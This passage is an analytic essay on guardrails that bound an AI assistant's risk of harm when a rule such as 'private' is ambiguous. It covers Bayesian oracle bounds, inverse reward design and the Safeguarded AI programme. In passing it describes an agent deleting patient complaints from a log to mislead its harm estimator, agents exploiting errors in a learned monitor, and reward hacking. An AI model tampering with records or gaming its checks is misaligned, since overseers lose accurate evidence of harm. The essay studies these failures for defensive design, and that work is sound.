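Suppose the patient's email provider scans messages to choose advertisements. If "sharing" includes disclosure to the provider, every reminder is a breach. Nobody put this reading on the list, so the average stays at 0.036 and the worst case at 0.3. A weight of about 1.5% on the missing reading would have pushed the average over the limit.

The worst-case calculation still blocks this reminder, but only because of a different reading. If the patient uses a private address, the three listed risks might be 0, 0 and 0.02. The average and the worst case are then both within the limit, and the listed readings agree, so the assistant sends the reminder without asking anyone. If the missing reading is right, every such reminder breaches the patient's privacy.

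The owner could add a catch-all candidate for "something we haven't thought of", but would have to say how likely each action is to violate it. If the owner says 100% for every action, the worst-case rule forbids everything, and the average rule adds the same amount to every action's risk, which doesn't help the assistant tell risky actions from safe ones.

### Learning the weights while bounding the risk

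In the reminder example, the owner guessed the weights. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* whether a guardrail could learn them from data and still bound the true risk. They begin with several theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct, though it isn't known which. Most of the theories may be wrong about a harm, but the highest estimate among them can't be lower than the correct theory's estimate.

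In their mathematics, a *theory* $\tau$ assigns a probability to every observation and to harm after each action. Its *posterior* is its weight after the data $D$ are observed, which is proportional to its *prior*, or starting weight, times the probability it assigned to those data. $h(\tau)$ is the probability of harm from the proposed action according to $\tau$, and $\tau^*$ is the true theory.

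In the simplest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm, so

$$P(\tilde\tau \mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau) \ \ge\ P(\tau^* \mid D)\,h(\tau^*)$$

If the true theory has nonzero prior probability and no two theories make identical predictions, the true theory eventually has the largest posterior. From then on, $P(\tilde\tau \mid D)$ can't exceed $P(\tau^* \mid D)$, so $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least $h(\tau^*)$. The guardrail can then use $h(\tilde\tau)$ as an upper bound on the true risk, though the theorem doesn't specify how much data this requires. For the reminder, the products are 0, 0.006 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the 30% risk from the strictest reading and blocks the message.

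An agent's observations aren't independent draws, because its own actions affect what it observes. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use an earlier result: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. This gives

$$h(\tau^*) \ \le\ \frac{\max_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,h(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}$$

The bound is useless when it is 1 or more, since no probability exceeds 1. For example, if the largest product is 0.03, $\delta$ = 0.05 and the prior on the true theory is 0.1, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 6.

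The guardrail gets a better bound by discarding implausible theories. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it kept. For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the fractions are 1, 0.33 and 0.1. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, the guardrail drops the third theory, which is the strictest, and allows the reminder at a risk of 2%. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, it keeps all three and blocks the reminder.

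The guarantee holds, again with probability at least $1-\delta$, only if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior of the true theory. Nobody knows which theory is true, so a careful owner would use the smallest prior on the list. If that prior is 0.1 and $\delta$ = 0.05, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.005, and the guardrail has to keep the strictest reading.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten bits determines the average reward of each action, so there are 1,024 theories, all equally likely at the start. The game "explodes" and ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, which imitates a business whose profits conflict with safety. Each game lasts at most 25 steps, and the team played 10,000 games at each setting.

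A guardrail that used the average risk prevented all explosions when its limit was strict but allowed many when the limit was looser. The performance of the guardrail that discards implausible theories depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 1, it rarely blocked anything and the game often exploded. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did about as well as the guardrail that used the average risk.

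With 1,024 equally likely theories, the guarantee is vacuous unless $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, and $\delta$ = 0.05 requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. Lowering $\alpha$ can only make the guardrail keep more theories and block more actions, so the settings with a guarantee are at the end of the range where it blocks almost everything. With larger values of $\alpha$, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. It usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true risk was 50%.

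The true theory was always among the 1,024, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when it is missing. In that case, with independent data, the posterior concentrates on the theories that best predict the observations, and these may be wrong about harm.

Data may also fail to distinguish between the theories on the list. The three readings of "private" make identical predictions about the mail server's logs, so a million logged reminders would leave their weights at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the system records complaints from patients, those could change the weights.

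Bengio and colleagues discuss how such a record can mislead. Harm could mean that a patient suffered a breach or that the log contains a complaint, and while the log is accurate, the two theories fit the data equally well. If the agent deletes a complaint, the log shows no harm, so the data favour the second theory. A guardrail that keeps both theories could block the first deletion, provided the breach theory also counts tampering with the log as harmful.

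The paper leaves the practical problems unsolved. Computing the posteriors is hard, and a neural network that estimates them may have errors that the agent learns to exploit. The paper's bounds also don't limit how often a guardrail blocks harmless actions. One suggestion is to let the agent learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

### A written objective as evidence of intent

What the owner has already written also provides evidence about which reading is right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers write a reward function with particular training scenarios in mind. It may lead to bad behaviour in a new scenario, such as a new type of terrain. They therefore treat the written reward $\tilde r$ as an observation about the true objective $r^*$ and infer

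$$P(r^* \mid \tilde r) \ \propto\ P(\tilde r \mid r^*)\,P(r^*)$$

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains the assumption behind the first factor, which is that a designer is likely to choose a reward that produces good behaviour in the training environment, as measured by the true objective.

The same reasoning applies to a rule. Suppose the clinic wrote "Never email records to outsiders" when the assistant could send things only by email. The clinic might have meant to forbid only email, or any disclosure. It would probably have written the same sentence under either intention, say with 90% probability. If the two intentions were equally likely beforehand, they are still equally likely after the assistant reads the rule. When the owner later adds a tool for public links, the assistant should treat it with caution, because there is a 50% chance that the clinic would object.

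Now suppose the assistant could already create public links when the clinic wrote the rule. A clinic that wanted to forbid all disclosure would probably have mentioned links, so it might have written the email-only sentence 10% of the time. The chance that it meant to forbid any disclosure falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. The same wording is weaker evidence about links if links didn't exist at the time.

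Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the inferred objectives to plan cautiously in new environments. They report that this can reduce side effects and *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns the written reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A later method, described in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines these rewards as evidence of one intention. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the system can also ask the user about situations in which it is very uncertain.

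Like the bounds on harm, all of this depends on the true objective being among the candidates. It also depends on the designer having noticed how the rule worked in practice. If a clinic never read the assistant's emails, it might keep a bad rule for years, and the rule would be poor evidence of what the clinic wanted.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In a reach-avoid problem, these three parts correspond to the dynamics, the avoid set, and the computation that proves the agent stays out of the avoid set. The framework allows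 a probability distribution over specifications, so it can include several candidate avoid sets.

The paper ranks specifications by how much safety they would provide if they worked. Level 0 has no specification. The clinic examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | Type of specification | Example for the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human judges rely on intuition | Staff review the assistant's emails |
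| 2 | An opaque AI system interprets ordinary language | A judge applies "don't share private information" |
| 3 | People write limited rules formally | Results go only to approved addresses |
| 4 | A logical rule contains learned concepts | A neural network decides what "contains personal data" |
| 5 | AI writes the parts and people audit them all | Staff check an AI's definition of each term |
| 6 | People write comprehensive rules formally | A full formal definition of a privacy breach |
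| 7 | The specification covers everything people want | Every patient's wishes in every situation |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest several ways to obtain a specification. Engineers can write one for a whole system even if they can't write one for each component. For example, they can define a safe distance for a self-driving car without a formal definition of what a pedestrian looks like. They can also choose a condition that is stricter than safety requires, such as that the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world.

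Another option is to learn the specification from people's behaviour or feedback, but most such data fit more than one objective, no matter how much is collected. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, a person and an AI system share an objective that only the person knows, so the AI has a reason to ask questions and accept correction. This approach also requires assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences.

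The paper acknowledges that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI system optimises for the substitute. It recommends starting with tasks that avoid this problem, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain pathogens.

### Objections and replies

A safety guarantee can include the model's uncertainty, which is how Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most 0.1% at each step, a 50-step plan that is safe according to the model is actually safe with probability at least $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. This answers the objection only if someone can justify the 0.1% figure, which is much harder for a model of a patient's family than for a model of a valve.

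They also argue that if an AI system were dangerous because it could reliably carry out complicated plans, its existence would show that accurate models are possible. That seems right for the parts of the world that matter to the AI's plan. But an AI system can steal a password without being able to predict how a leaked diagnosis would affect a marriage, and a safety guarantee may require that prediction.

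Their broadest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps, because people can inspect an explicit assumption and software can monitor it while the agent runs. But the assumption can still be false, and a proof may lead people to check it less carefully.

The specification is harder to defend than the world model. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports on companies that use AI to prove software free of bugs, including one led by Clark Barrett, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. Metz points out that someone must first specify formally how the software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. This is a bigger problem for a rule about privacy than for ordinary software.

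Dalrymple and colleagues respond that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. Using a judge that reads ordinary language avoids the formal statement but gives up the proof. They also expect AI to help by criticising specifications and finding cases in which two candidate specifications differ. This second point is more persuasive because a person can assess such a case without trusting the AI that found it. For example, the manager can say whether the reminder to a shared address is acceptable without understanding a formula.

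### Where Safeguarded AI stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in the sources here is a British government programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and first directed by David Dalrymple. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

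ARIA has since cancelled a phase of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from the cancelled phase to tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

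Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, has taken over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, and will end in late 2027. ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

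These changes reflect judgements about politics and the pace of AI, and they aren't evidence that the mathematics fails. But they move the demonstrations towards harms that engineers can define exactly. In its call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA (2026) describes formal methods as producing proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. An engineer can write down much of what a firewall's specification should include.

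Ammann points out that as AI takes over finding proofs, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions. The revised plan therefore includes developing tools that help people state what they want and show them edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also includes research on how groups with different views can agree on acceptable risks. This research matters for the clinic if the three readings of "private" belong to different patients, because no amount of evidence would then make one reading right for everybody.

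### When asking helps

Asking is useful when the person knows something the agent doesn't. The manager can say what the clinic treats as private, and the patient can say whether she would mind, but neither can say whether her brother will open the email. A receptionist who sees only the draft may not know any of this, in which case her approval is little evidence that the email is safe to send.

A person may also think of a reading that nobody listed, such as the one about the email provider, but only if the assistant asks. If it asks only when the listed readings disagree, it will never ask about reminders to a private address. The owner could have it occasionally ask about actions on which all the listed readings agree, so that people have a chance to notice a missing one.

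A longer list of readings produces more questions. Suppose there are 20 unusual readings, and 2% of otherwise acceptable emails count as harmful under each one, independently of the others. About 33% of the emails then count as harmful under at least one reading, so an assistant that sends 200 a day has to ask about roughly 66 of them. People who answer that many questions may stop reading them carefully.

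The assistant can ask fewer questions by asking about the rule instead of each message. If the clinic sends 1,000 reminders to shared addresses and each question takes a minute, asking every time takes almost 17 hours. Asking once whether appointments are private settles all 1,000 cases. At an average breach risk of 3.6% per reminder, that one question could prevent about 36 breaches.

Letting the agent ask only when it reports low confidence would be risky, because its stated confidence may be unreliable. In a study of uncertainty in language-model agents, Lin and colleagues found that averaging over whole tasks hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages. Those stages are when a question matters most for an assistant that gathers information and then sends it. Lin and colleagues also argue for estimating whether a change of behaviour now would alter the outcome, rather than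 the probability of failure. A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does.

### When stopping does harm

Halting can itself cause harm. For example, a patient who gets no reminder may miss her biopsy. The bandit experiment didn't have this problem, because if the guardrail rejected every action, the game ended and the only loss was the reward. The certified shield for tool-using agents also treats HALT as safe.

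Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, the reminder would prevent it, and every reading counts it as a harm. Not sending then carries a 10% risk on every reading, so the average rule permits only sending, which has an average risk of 3.6%. The worst-case and union rules forbid both options, because the worst-case risk is 30% for sending and 10% for not sending, and the limit is 5%. An owner who then chose the option with the lower worst-case risk would not send the reminder, contrary to the average rule.

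The choice of baseline can hide this problem. Ammann gives the example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. This stops the owner from blaming the assistant for harms it didn't cause. But doing nothing always meets such a limit because it is the baseline, even if the patient misses her biopsy. The clinic would need a separate rule requiring the assistant to send reminders.

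Asking takes time, so the assistant has to ask early enough to get an answer. If the reminder is useful only until 5 p.m. and staff take up to three hours to reply, the assistant has to ask by 2 p.m. A guardrail that checks the email at 4:50, just before the assistant sends it, will detect that the readings conflict, but staff may not reply in time. The clinic should decide beforehand whether the assistant sends the reminder in that case.
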